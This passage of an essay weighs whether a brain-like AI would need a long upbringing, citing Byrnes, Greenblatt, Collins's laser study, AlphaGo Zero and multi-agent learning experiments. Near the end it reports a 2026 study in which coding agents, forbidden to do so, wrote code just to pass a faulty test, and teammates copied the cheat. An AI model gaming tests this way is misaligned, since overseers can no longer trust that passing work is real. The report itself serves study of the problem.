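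In 2021, Byrnes guessed that this engineering might take three to six years, from a rough research program to polished software that runs well on many chips. He also thought it plausible that training runs would add less than five years. By 2025 he expected most of the engineering to happen while the algorithm still looked irrelevant, before his two-year countdown begins. His estimate of a couple of weeks therefore covers one training run at the end of that work, not the whole delay after somebody discovers the algorithm.

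The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case for a slower process in a comment under the 2025 post. He expects early versions of a new kind of AI to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. Closing that gap would take a while, even if the basic idea were simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to reach their current state. He expects someone to have trained a system that automates much of AI research, using a far larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card.

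In his July 2026 addition, Byrnes argues that the long series of efficiency improvements in LLMs came from features that a brain-like AI wouldn't share, especially their reliance on huge amounts of data and computation. This is a reason not to assume that brain-like AI would go through a similar series of improvements. But it doesn't show that the first working version would be efficient, and first versions of complicated software seldom are.

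Greenblatt's 1,000-fold penalty would raise the computation for a childhood from 4 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take ten H100s about 1,300 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do it in about seven weeks at full speed, if the algorithm could use them all. If the first version were this inefficient, only a few large companies could run it and each failure would be expensive, but the upbringing still wouldn't have to take twenty years.

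Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take an AI from unimpressive to superhuman in under two weeks, before any larger group had built a powerful AI. The calculations here support his doubts about the small team more than they support the idea that everyone would face a long delay.

### Paying for one upbringing

Yudkowsky's point about copying software also affects the cost, because the expense of one upbringing could be spread over many copies. Even an upbringing that took ten years would soon seem cheap. If it cost $10 million and a company made a million copies of the result, each copy's share would be $10.

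Copying doesn't shorten the first upbringing, so it is no reason to expect a shorter wait between discovering the algorithm and having a capable agent. After that, though, such machines could spread very fast. A country that needs more doctors has to plan decades ahead, but a company with one competent machine could have thousands the same day, limited only by its chips.

Saved copies would also shorten trial and error. If the first half of an upbringing went well, researchers could save the result and start every later attempt from there. At 100-fold speed, one first half and twenty attempts at the second would take 2.1 years, compared with four years for twenty complete upbringings. But this works only if the faults arise in the second half and the learning algorithm stays the same. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that an AI that designed itself a better learning algorithm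 would have to run a new training cycle to benefit from it. A brain-like machine would then need a new upbringing each time it improved itself this way.

Copying might even make the first upbringing longer. No parent would spend years building a simulated restaurant to teach one child to run a real one, but a company that planned to sell a hundred thousand copies of an AI manager might. One reply to Byrnes's post suggests that people invest too little in such preparation because each person can use the result only once. Byrnes objects that people learn to run restaurants without such a project, and he expects a brain-like AI to do the same. Both could be right if the first machines learn on the job and later ones get a more expensive education because it is profitable.

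Once one machine had been brought up, it could also help to raise the next. It could talk, answer questions and correct mistakes at machine speed, so a new design would not have to wait for human teachers. Its pupils might also learn its mistakes, and if all their teachers were identical copies, none of them would notice.

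## Whether written human culture can stand in for an upbringing

The first brain-like machine would have no older machine to teach it, but it might not need one. People have already written down much of what they know, and a company can copy a large part of that record onto a rack of disks. The third step of the argument from upbringing is that nobody can supply the content both cheaply and quickly. That step would look doubtful if a program could take in the written record at once, instead of being taught it piece by piece like a child. LLMs are the main evidence that this is possible, since developers train them on a large part of the record in months.

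### How a model learns from text

Developers first break the text into tokens. The model takes in a stretch of it and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The usual measure of error for each token is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose the text is the sum from earlier, 7,896 ÷ 24, and the next token is 329. If the model gives 329 a probability of 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. If it gives 50 percent, the loss is 0.7. A model could memorize this sum, but there are far too many sums to memorize them all, so it can reduce its average loss further by picking up some of the method.

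A confused child can ask for an explanation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that if Alice says something he doesn't understand, he notices and replies "huh?" He doesn't usually start repeating her words whenever the same situation comes up. An LLM in its first stage of training can't ask. It receives text in whatever order the developers chose, and a baffling passage changes its parameters without anyone explaining it. A finished chatbot may ask a user to clarify something, but the answer normally helps only in that conversation.

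Children also choose what to learn about. In a 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the psychologist Laura Schulz gives the example of toddlers putting clothespins on a cat, which nobody tells them to do. Her colleague Jacob Andreas thinks developers may be building language models backwards, because they start from written language, a product of human intelligence, and skip the learning that comes first in children. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko adds that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still think logically.

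The aphasia evidence is a weaker objection to learning from text than it seems, because most of the people with aphasia had a lifetime of conversation before they lost their language. Text could teach a way of reasoning even if the adult brain doesn't use language to carry it out.

### Libraries and readers

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that LLMs are developing minds. They compare LLMs to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, writes in a blog post that ideas can't pass directly from one mind to another but have to go through speech, diagrams or demonstrations, and that a cultural technology changes how this happens. By this definition, a steam engine isn't a cultural technology, although steam changed culture a great deal.

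Farrell and colleagues also compare LLMs to markets. A price summarizes what many buyers and producers know, and people can act on the price without learning the details. An LLM also loses detail when it summarizes a huge amount of text, and it lets people do new things with that text, such as turning a flowery argument into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

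If they are right, text supplies knowledge but not an agent that can understand and use it, and much of an upbringing goes into producing that agent. They think a machine could be an intelligent agent, since brains show that it is possible. But in March 2025 they thought the systems attempting this were still very far from human abilities such as building new models of a changing world and revising them.

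Comparing an LLM to a library explains where its knowledge comes from, but not what it can do with that knowledge. A careers adviser who has read a thousand cover letters also passes on what earlier applicants worked out, but that doesn't make her a library. Farrell and colleagues do draw a testable prediction from the comparison, which is that large models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones.

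### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) had already tested something similar in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They asked children, adults and LLMs to solve problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, choosing from a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but a teapot has a round base to trace.

Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time and adults about 96 percent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored about 76 percent, and the other models did worse. The models came closer to people when asked only which objects belonged together. Yiu and colleagues concluded that LLMs were good at imitation but worse at innovation. Even so, GPT-4's score was much closer to the children's than to the one-third expected from guessing.

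Inventing a tool is hard for children too. *Lomekwi* (2026), which tests whether LLMs discover tools for themselves, cites research showing that children can invent a tool only years after they can use an equivalent one that someone has shown them.

Researchers have also tested LLMs on a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the earlier results. GPT-3 and PaLM, two early LLMs, couldn't work out the machine's rule from observations. LLM agents tested in 2025 did well when any one of the right objects would turn the machine on, but failed when it needed several together. Adults tend to make the same mistake, while young children are more open to both possibilities.

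In a newer version, from *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six LLMs could test any combination of four objects before answering. They had to find out which objects mattered, and whether the machine needed any one of those (the "any" rule) or all of them (the "all" rule). Each object either matters or doesn't, and either rule could apply, so there are 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible answers. The "all" rule is harder because a successful test of two objects together doesn't show whether both were necessary.

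| Who took the test | Solved "any" rule | Solved "all" rule | Average tests when successful on "all" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that the best people searched more efficiently, needing only 8.5 tests for the "all" rule. But that group was six people chosen for their success, so the comparison is lopsided. The study tested no children, and GPT-5 has had several successors since. Choosing experiments and dropping ideas that fail is close to what Farrell and colleagues said large models couldn't do, though this puzzle was very small, with only 32 possible answers.

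A tool-use test gave much worse results. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten LLMs about 14,000 household problems that called for an unusual use of an object, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. GPT-5.2 chose the intended object in 52 percent of problems, but chose both the intended object and the right part of it in only 18 percent. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored higher, at 62 and 26 percent. Models did better when the unusual use was relatively common, as Farrell and colleagues would expect.

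These scores may understate what the models can do. Qian and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate the object descriptions and the problems, and an LLM to check that each intended solution was the best available. A model that found a different workable solution would still be marked wrong. The 18 percent score is also hard to judge without scores from people on the same problems.

### What the laser builders couldn't read

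A machine can't learn from text what nobody has written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied such a case in the early 1970s. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and seven British laboratories were trying to build their own. They had published papers, trained physicists and enough money, since the equipment cost at most about £2,000. But in *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found nobody who had built a working laser using written sources alone. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned people who already had one, or had taken on someone with experience.

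Some of the difficulty was deliberate. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always showed that its authors had done the work but never included enough detail for rivals to repeat it. Other details were missing because the builders didn't know they mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026) return to one example in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The laser's capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The laser then failed because the wire to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, often without knowing why this helped.

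Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which proved impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

Collins calls what the visitors picked up *tacit knowledge*, defined in Collins (2001) as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, put into words, formulas or diagrams. The difference between "can't" and "don't" matters a great deal for a machine. The advice about the capacitor was easy to write down once people understood inductance, and a later article on a TEA laser included scale drawings and part numbers. Even then, one American team began by phoning the article's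 authors to check the measurements.

A video would have shown where the capacitor went, but not that its position mattered. Collins reports that visitors who examined a laser closely could still miss the crucial part, even when nobody was hiding anything. A machine that watched hundreds of lasers work or fail might find the pattern. There is also evidence that people learn less from watching than from doing. In the experiment by Samiei and colleagues, adults who ran their own tests of the "all" rule identified the right objects 69 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for adults who watched a recording of the same tests.

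A simulation of the circuit would have revealed the problem only if the programmer had included the inductance of the wire, which many builders didn't know was important. Practice with a real laser is more dependable. The Canadian laboratory had nobody to visit and built the first of these lasers by trial and error, after experts had said the idea couldn't work. A machine with access to a workshop could do the same, but making and testing the parts would take it as long as it takes people. The laser study is therefore good evidence that text leaves gaps, but not that only a human teacher can fill them.

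Collins and Thorne argue that LLMs also miss the conversations in which experts decide what to take seriously. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper attacking the standard method of detection, and they ignored it. Their reasons included its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and a feeling that this sort of argument was out of date. An LLM could find some of this in print, such as the author's publication record. Collins and Thorne accept that it might reach similar judgments from written sources, and that an AI that handles speech might one day learn by joining a group of experts. But Collins spent 45 years among those physicists and still lacked their general training in physics, so he and Thorne think the AI would need a well-ordered apprenticeship, not just more conversation.

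Text can also teach things that nobody states in it. LLMs, like native speakers, write fluent English without relying on a grammar book. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, this means that one internal mechanism produces all the behavior that a rule would describe, whether or not anyone can state the rule. This sense differs from Collins's, and tacit knowledge of this kind doesn't help with capacitors.

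### A proof that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne go further and say that LLMs are at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. They attribute sudden improvements largely to changes in what people have written. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed a version of a famous probability puzzle in which the usual answer is wrong, but LLMs got it right a year or so later. Collins and Thorne think the LLMs improved because people had published the solution or developers had corrected the models by hand.

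That explanation can't account for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture, from 2002, is about problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least about 88 percent of the maximum. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy.

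No human text contained the proof, so the system couldn't have looked it up. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A computer has also checked a version of the proof line by line. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to very settled sciences, where progress takes time and resources but no creativity. Mathematics partly fits that description because its rules are fixed, but this proof doesn't, because it used a new construction to solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than twenty years.

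The proof also counts against Byrnes's view that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for LLMs, at least in mathematics. It doesn't refute his separate prediction that LLMs will never found and run a large company without help.

The system still depended on culture, because it learned from text that contained the conjecture, the theory of hard problems and decades of work on related proofs. A human mathematician who proved the conjecture would have relied on the same work, and we would count learning it as part of her education. The proof therefore supports the idea that written culture can replace much of an upbringing. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a published proof, unlike an article about a laser, is supposed to include everything a reader needs to check it.

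### Starting from an LLM or learning from one

Someone who discovered the brain's learning algorithm would probably not want to start with a machine that knew as little as a newborn if LLMs were available. They could build the algorithm into an existing LLM, so that the combined system started with most of the LLM's knowledge. This might not work, because a brain-like algorithm could store knowledge in such a different form that it couldn't use the LLM's parameters. Using an LLM as a tutor avoids that problem. If the pupil needed 10,000 hours of conversation, and it and the tutor both ran 100 times faster than people, the tutoring would take 100 hours, or about four days.

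Combining LLMs with brain-like learning would probably shorten the upbringing, but it could also make progress more gradual. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to attract little money or attention until it can do things that LLMs can't, which is one reason he expects a sudden jump. A combined system could be useful much earlier. For example, a company that understood only how the brain learns on the job could add that to an LLM, sell the result, and add the next piece once somebody discovered it. Competitors and governments would see each improvement. The last discovery might lead to a capable agent within days, but the previous version would already be very capable.

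Byrnes doubts that things would go this way. He thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, and expects them to help researchers find the right one only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. He also thinks a brain-like AI would have to build its own understanding from the start and couldn't simply take over an adult's. If it merely repeated what it heard, it would, in his view, do nothing that LLMs don't already do better.

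These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could transplant an LLM's knowledge into a brain-like learner, but weaker reasons to doubt that an LLM could tutor one. A learner that notices its own confusion benefits from having someone to answer its questions. Byrnes himself would give the machine YouTube and the rest of the internet. An LLM could answer many more questions than a busy person could, though the machine would need some way to notice when its tutor was wrong.

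Designers could also prepare a network for language before showing it any human text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial "languages", which are sequences of symbols produced by randomly generated systems of causes and effects. This training was meant to give the model something like a child's expectations about what a language can be. When researchers put numerals in its prompt, it learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately. It still needed numerals, which people invented, but it needed very little human material to start using them.

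The computer scientist Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that LLMs take in human knowledge through their training text. She is objecting to the way people often cite LLMs in support of *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Rogers quotes his remark to Patel in 2025 that LLMs are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

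An LLM's success is therefore poor evidence that a general learning algorithm can do without culture. The same would be true of a brain-like algorithm that started from an LLM or learned from one. Rogers thinks language models can't avoid depending on culture. Developers can generate as many artificial summaries as they like to teach a model what a summary looks like, but they can't make up the facts that go into it. Mathematics is different, because a computer can check a new proof without human help.

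## Whether machines can build up knowledge without human culture

A machine that can check its own proofs might work out much of what people would otherwise have to teach it, but Chollet's 2017 essay gives a reason to doubt this. In passages that MIRI reprinted, he argues that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", which includes books, computers, mathematics and science. He thinks individual brains never held back the design of AI. On this view, a machine with a better brain would contribute to civilization like everyone else, but would gain little from the better brain alone.

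Yudkowsky answers with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. People learn Go from stronger players and records of old games, and he wouldn't expect even the most talented person to work all of that out alone and then beat a low-ranked professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, saw no human games, and overtook centuries of human Go in three days. It learned by *self-play*, which means playing against copies of itself. Yudkowsky thinks civilization also developed by a kind of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't overtake human reasoning and science in the same way.

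The point about aliens shows that culture can grow without an outside teacher, but not that it can grow quickly, because people took many thousands of years to build theirs. The argument that machines could do it quickly depends on AlphaGo Zero and on how closely other fields resemble Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the program trained:

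1. A neural network that starts with random parameters looks at the board. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favors moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The moves it explores most are usually much better than the network's first guesses.
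3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual outcome.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over and produces the next games.

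The measure of error in the fourth step is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where

- **z** is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win, and −1 if that player lost;
- **v** is the network's estimate of z;
- **p** is the probability the network gave to a move and **π** the probability from the search, with the sum running over all moves;
- **θ** stands for the network's parameters and **c** is a small constant, so the last term discourages extreme values.

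If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The network therefore always learns from a somewhat better player, the same network with time to look ahead.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days on 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had also started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

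Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals study, and later favored previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", chains of captures that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

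### What Go provides that most fields don't

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers gave it exact rules, an exact way of scoring and a network laid out like the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to play. Chollet could fairly add that civilization invented the game, the chips and the learning method, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who is asking what a learner would need once people had built it.

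A more serious difference is how easily the program could gain experience. Someone who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million. The program needed three days because it played about 19 games a second, and losing a game had almost no consequences. It learned in little time, but its sample efficiency was poor because it needed so many games.

The program also knew exactly what position each move would produce, so it could look ahead without making mistakes about the board. The fully trained program scored 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it, on a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Doctors can't look ahead this way, because they have no perfect copies of a patient on which to test treatments before choosing one.

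Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because both sides improve together. One side wins every game, so even two players moving at random produce something to learn from. By contrast, a program attempting a very hard proof might fail a million times without getting any indication of which attempts were better.

Other fields resemble Go to different degrees.

| Field | What tests an attempt | Usual wait | What is missing compared with Go |
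|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in a formal language | A proof checker | Seconds or minutes | Credit for partial progress, and a verdict on which theorems matter |
| Software | Automatic tests, then users | Seconds, then months | Tests that cover everything users need |
| Engineering | Simulations, then prototypes | Hours to years | An exact simulation, and free failures |
| Medicine | Trials with patients | Months to years | Safe failures, and identical patients |
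| Laws, schools and companies | What happens after a change | Years to decades | Many attempts, and clear comparisons |

Proofs come closest, which helps explain AI's recent rapid progress in mathematics. Silver and colleagues wrote that their method applied most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, including protein folding. DeepMind later made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold 2, but the program could not find a protein's true shape by playing against itself. It could make fast predictions because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out through slow experiments over several decades.

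### How much trial and error slows a learner

The essay *Limits to Learning* uses this difference to argue against a sudden rise of AI. It attributes AlphaGo Zero's explosive improvement to the virtually unlimited data that self-play provided. A computer can generate this data because people designed the game, so it can be reproduced perfectly. Nobody designed the physical world, so anyone who wants to do something new there has to try, fail and collect data. Rocket engineers succeeded only because they had the budget to fail many times. Physicists once made discoveries with back-yard experiments, but now need machines that cost billions. The essay concludes that without new data, a faster mind would only go over what it already knows.

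This is a good argument against expecting any machine to work out the world by reasoning alone. Its weakest step is the inference that gaining new knowledge must be slow because it needs data. The time depends on how many tests a learner needs, how long each takes and how many it can run at once.

Suppose one of 1,000 settings makes a machine work, and each test takes a month. Trying the settings in random order would take about 42 years on average. A learner that understood the machine well enough to rule out half the remaining settings with each test would need only ten months, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Testing all the settings at once on 1,000 machines would take one month. All three approaches collect data by trial and error, though few real problems can be split so evenly.

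The essay's own examples also leave room for simulation. In one, astronauts trained exhaustively in simulators before going to the moon. The simulators were inexact but close enough to save a great deal of practice in space. A machine could likewise use imperfect simulations to decide which real experiments are worth running.

Yudkowsky expects that even fast thinkers would have to wait for results. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, but who can't run new physics or biology experiments and have only ordinary computers to test their ideas on. He guesses that their progress might speed up 50-fold. If the waiting didn't speed up at all, this implies that it took up about 2 percent of the original time.

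AI research is a favorable case because its experiments run on computers. In another field where researchers spent half their time waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only double the rate of progress.

### Programs that learn by watching

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against copies of itself. Human culture also depends on people learning from others who know different things, and researchers have tried to reproduce this in machines.

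In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated 3D world with several colored spheres. An agent gained a point for entering a sphere in the right order and lost a point for a mistake. The order changed each episode, and nobody told the agent what it was. Part of the time, a bot scripted with the right order also visited the spheres.

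The researchers measured how much the agent learned from the bot with

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the bot's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores when the bot stays throughout, leaves halfway or never appears. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the bot leaves gets ½ + ¼, or 0.75. One that also remembers the route gets 1, and one that ignores the bot gets 0.

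In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot and then to remember its route. Later its CT score fell back toward 0 while its points kept rising, because it had learned to find the order in which to visit the spheres by experiment. It ended up slightly better than the bot, which wasted time going through the middle of each sphere when touching it was enough. Agents that trained alone scored nothing and learned to avoid the spheres. Copying the bot had helped the successful agents reach the point where they could experiment usefully.

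Besides a bot to learn from, the agents needed memory and an extra training task, predicting where the bot was, which made them pay attention to it. This supports the idea that a brain-like learner might need some built-in interest in others, though a very simple one was enough here.

In 1,000 trials where the spheres could be visited in either direction, the agent always chose the direction it had seen. It also copied the bot when the bot demonstrated the wrong order, and kept repeating that order after the bot had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest the agent did this because it had met only near-perfect experts in training. They used only one human demonstrator, a member of their own team.

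The agents described above learned from a bot that already had the answer. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether agents could improve over generations. The tasks were learning a sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a small grid, and finding a short route between cities when the agent couldn't see all their locations. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone.

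On all three tasks, a series of generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. In one version of the digit task, each generation was a complete training run that started from random parameters. The second generation already did better than an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations. Cook and colleagues think the lone agent got stuck in habits it formed early in training, while each new agent had a better example to learn from and none of those habits. So starting from scratch, which Yudkowsky counts as a human handicap, can sometimes help. Programmers who only ever copied their best machine would also copy its early mistakes.

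In another version, agents adapted without changing their parameters, but they had first trained beside a demonstrator with access to the answer. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate demonstrator later accumulated less knowledge, apparently because they had relied on the demonstrator too much. Those trained with a very erratic one never learned to use others' knowledge. The version that started from random parameters is better evidence that accumulation needs no outside teacher. But the researchers picked the best agent of each generation, the tasks were small, and every attempt was scored automatically.

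Agents don't automatically learn from others in harder settings. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) tested agents in a survival game where they gather materials and make tools. Agents that learned beside a trained expert did not do significantly better than those that learned alone, although they gained something from sharing tools. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) reports more success in a simpler world, where agents began to cultivate food without instruction and passed the habit on. Their form of social learning was cloning, which didn't include teaching or combining ideas from different agents.

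### Language models that learn from each other

LLM agents have absorbed a great deal of human culture, so studying them can show whether machines add to the culture they inherit, but not what machines would do without it.

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test eight points per function and then had to predict the rest. In one condition, the copies had a message board but were not told to use it. With the board, three of the 13 models improved clearly. Google's Argon 4 gained the most, from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect, while two OpenAI models gained about 0.1 each. Several others posted messages with little benefit, and some posted nothing.

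Five copies that pool their results can have up to 40 data points per function instead of eight, so much of the gain may come from having more data. That is a real advantage of working in a group, but it isn't the same as building on each other's ideas. The comparison also doesn't show how a single copy with 40 tests would have done.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, made a stricter comparison by counting each agent's computation. In their first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with different average rewards, and could use some of their computation to watch a peer. Agents that followed a simple hand-written rule for when to watch did better than agents that followed a similar rule alone. None of the three small LLMs tested clearly benefited from watching. When agents using one of these LLMs copied an option, it was better than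 their own best discovery in 93 percent of comparable cases, but the group stopped looking for better options.

In the second experiment, five agents wrote, copied and revised instructions for a task. Copying helped one model improve sooner and another save computation, but agents that copied did not clearly outperform independent learners using the same amount of computation with either model. With the second model, all five agents usually ended up with instructions descended from a single early revision, while agents working alone produced about five separate lines of instructions. The first model did better when Jha and colleagues spread its opportunities to copy across the run, presumably because the other agents then had time to produce something worth copying. The models in these experiments were far from the strongest available, so better ones might balance copying and independent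 work without this help.

Other experiments have produced parts of cumulative culture. The agents in *GlossoGen* (2026) invented languages and passed some of them on to agents that couldn't have constructed them alone. This resembles what the bees and chimpanzees did with their puzzle boxes, except that no human designed the solution. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, agents running on one model became more cooperative, those on another became less cooperative, and those on a third showed no reliable gain. These models are now old, but the result suggests that passing on advice can make a group worse as well as better.

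A habit can also spread because it exploits the feedback. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they couldn't have learned it from each other. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. From the second round on, the record showed agents which of their teammates' code had passed the tests, so they could copy a successful cheat.

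Knowledge can therefore spread among agents without improving. In Henrich's model, a craft improves because learners copy whoever is best at it. Vaid's agents could copy whatever had passed the tests, but one of the tests was wrong. Easily obtained feedback helps a machine culture only if it rewards what people want.

### One learner or many copies

Chollet compares an individual brain with a whole civilization. Yudkowsky replies that it hardly matters whether a machine is one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves like a single agent from outside. He also doubts that adding more human minds helps much. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky blames the crowd's loss on slow human speech, which let them share only a little of what each member knew.

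Kasparov's single game against the crowd is weak evidence about civilization. Kasparov, like the crowd, drew on a chess culture built up by generations of players. The crowd also didn't have years to specialize, test different ideas and keep the best, as scientists do.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but argued that a simulated population of even average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. On this argument, progress could be rapid even if most human ability comes from many people sharing what they learn, because a company could run many machines and let them share too.

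A rough calculation shows how fast such a group might rebuild human culture from nothing. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If they averaged 20 years of adult work, they accumulated 2 trillion years of experience. A million machines running 100 times faster than people would get 100 million years of experience each year, so they would take 20,000 years to match that total. But most human work repeats what people already know how to do. The machines would need only 20 years to match the time people spent trying new things if that was a thousandth of the total, and about a week if it was a millionth.

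Nobody knows the right fraction, and the machines would lose much of this advantage if they all tried the same things. To prevent that, their designers might have to give them different tasks or limit how early they could copy each other. The machines would also have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. Measuring a cancer drug's effect on five-year survival takes five years, however many machines work on it, unless they find an earlier sign that predicts survival.
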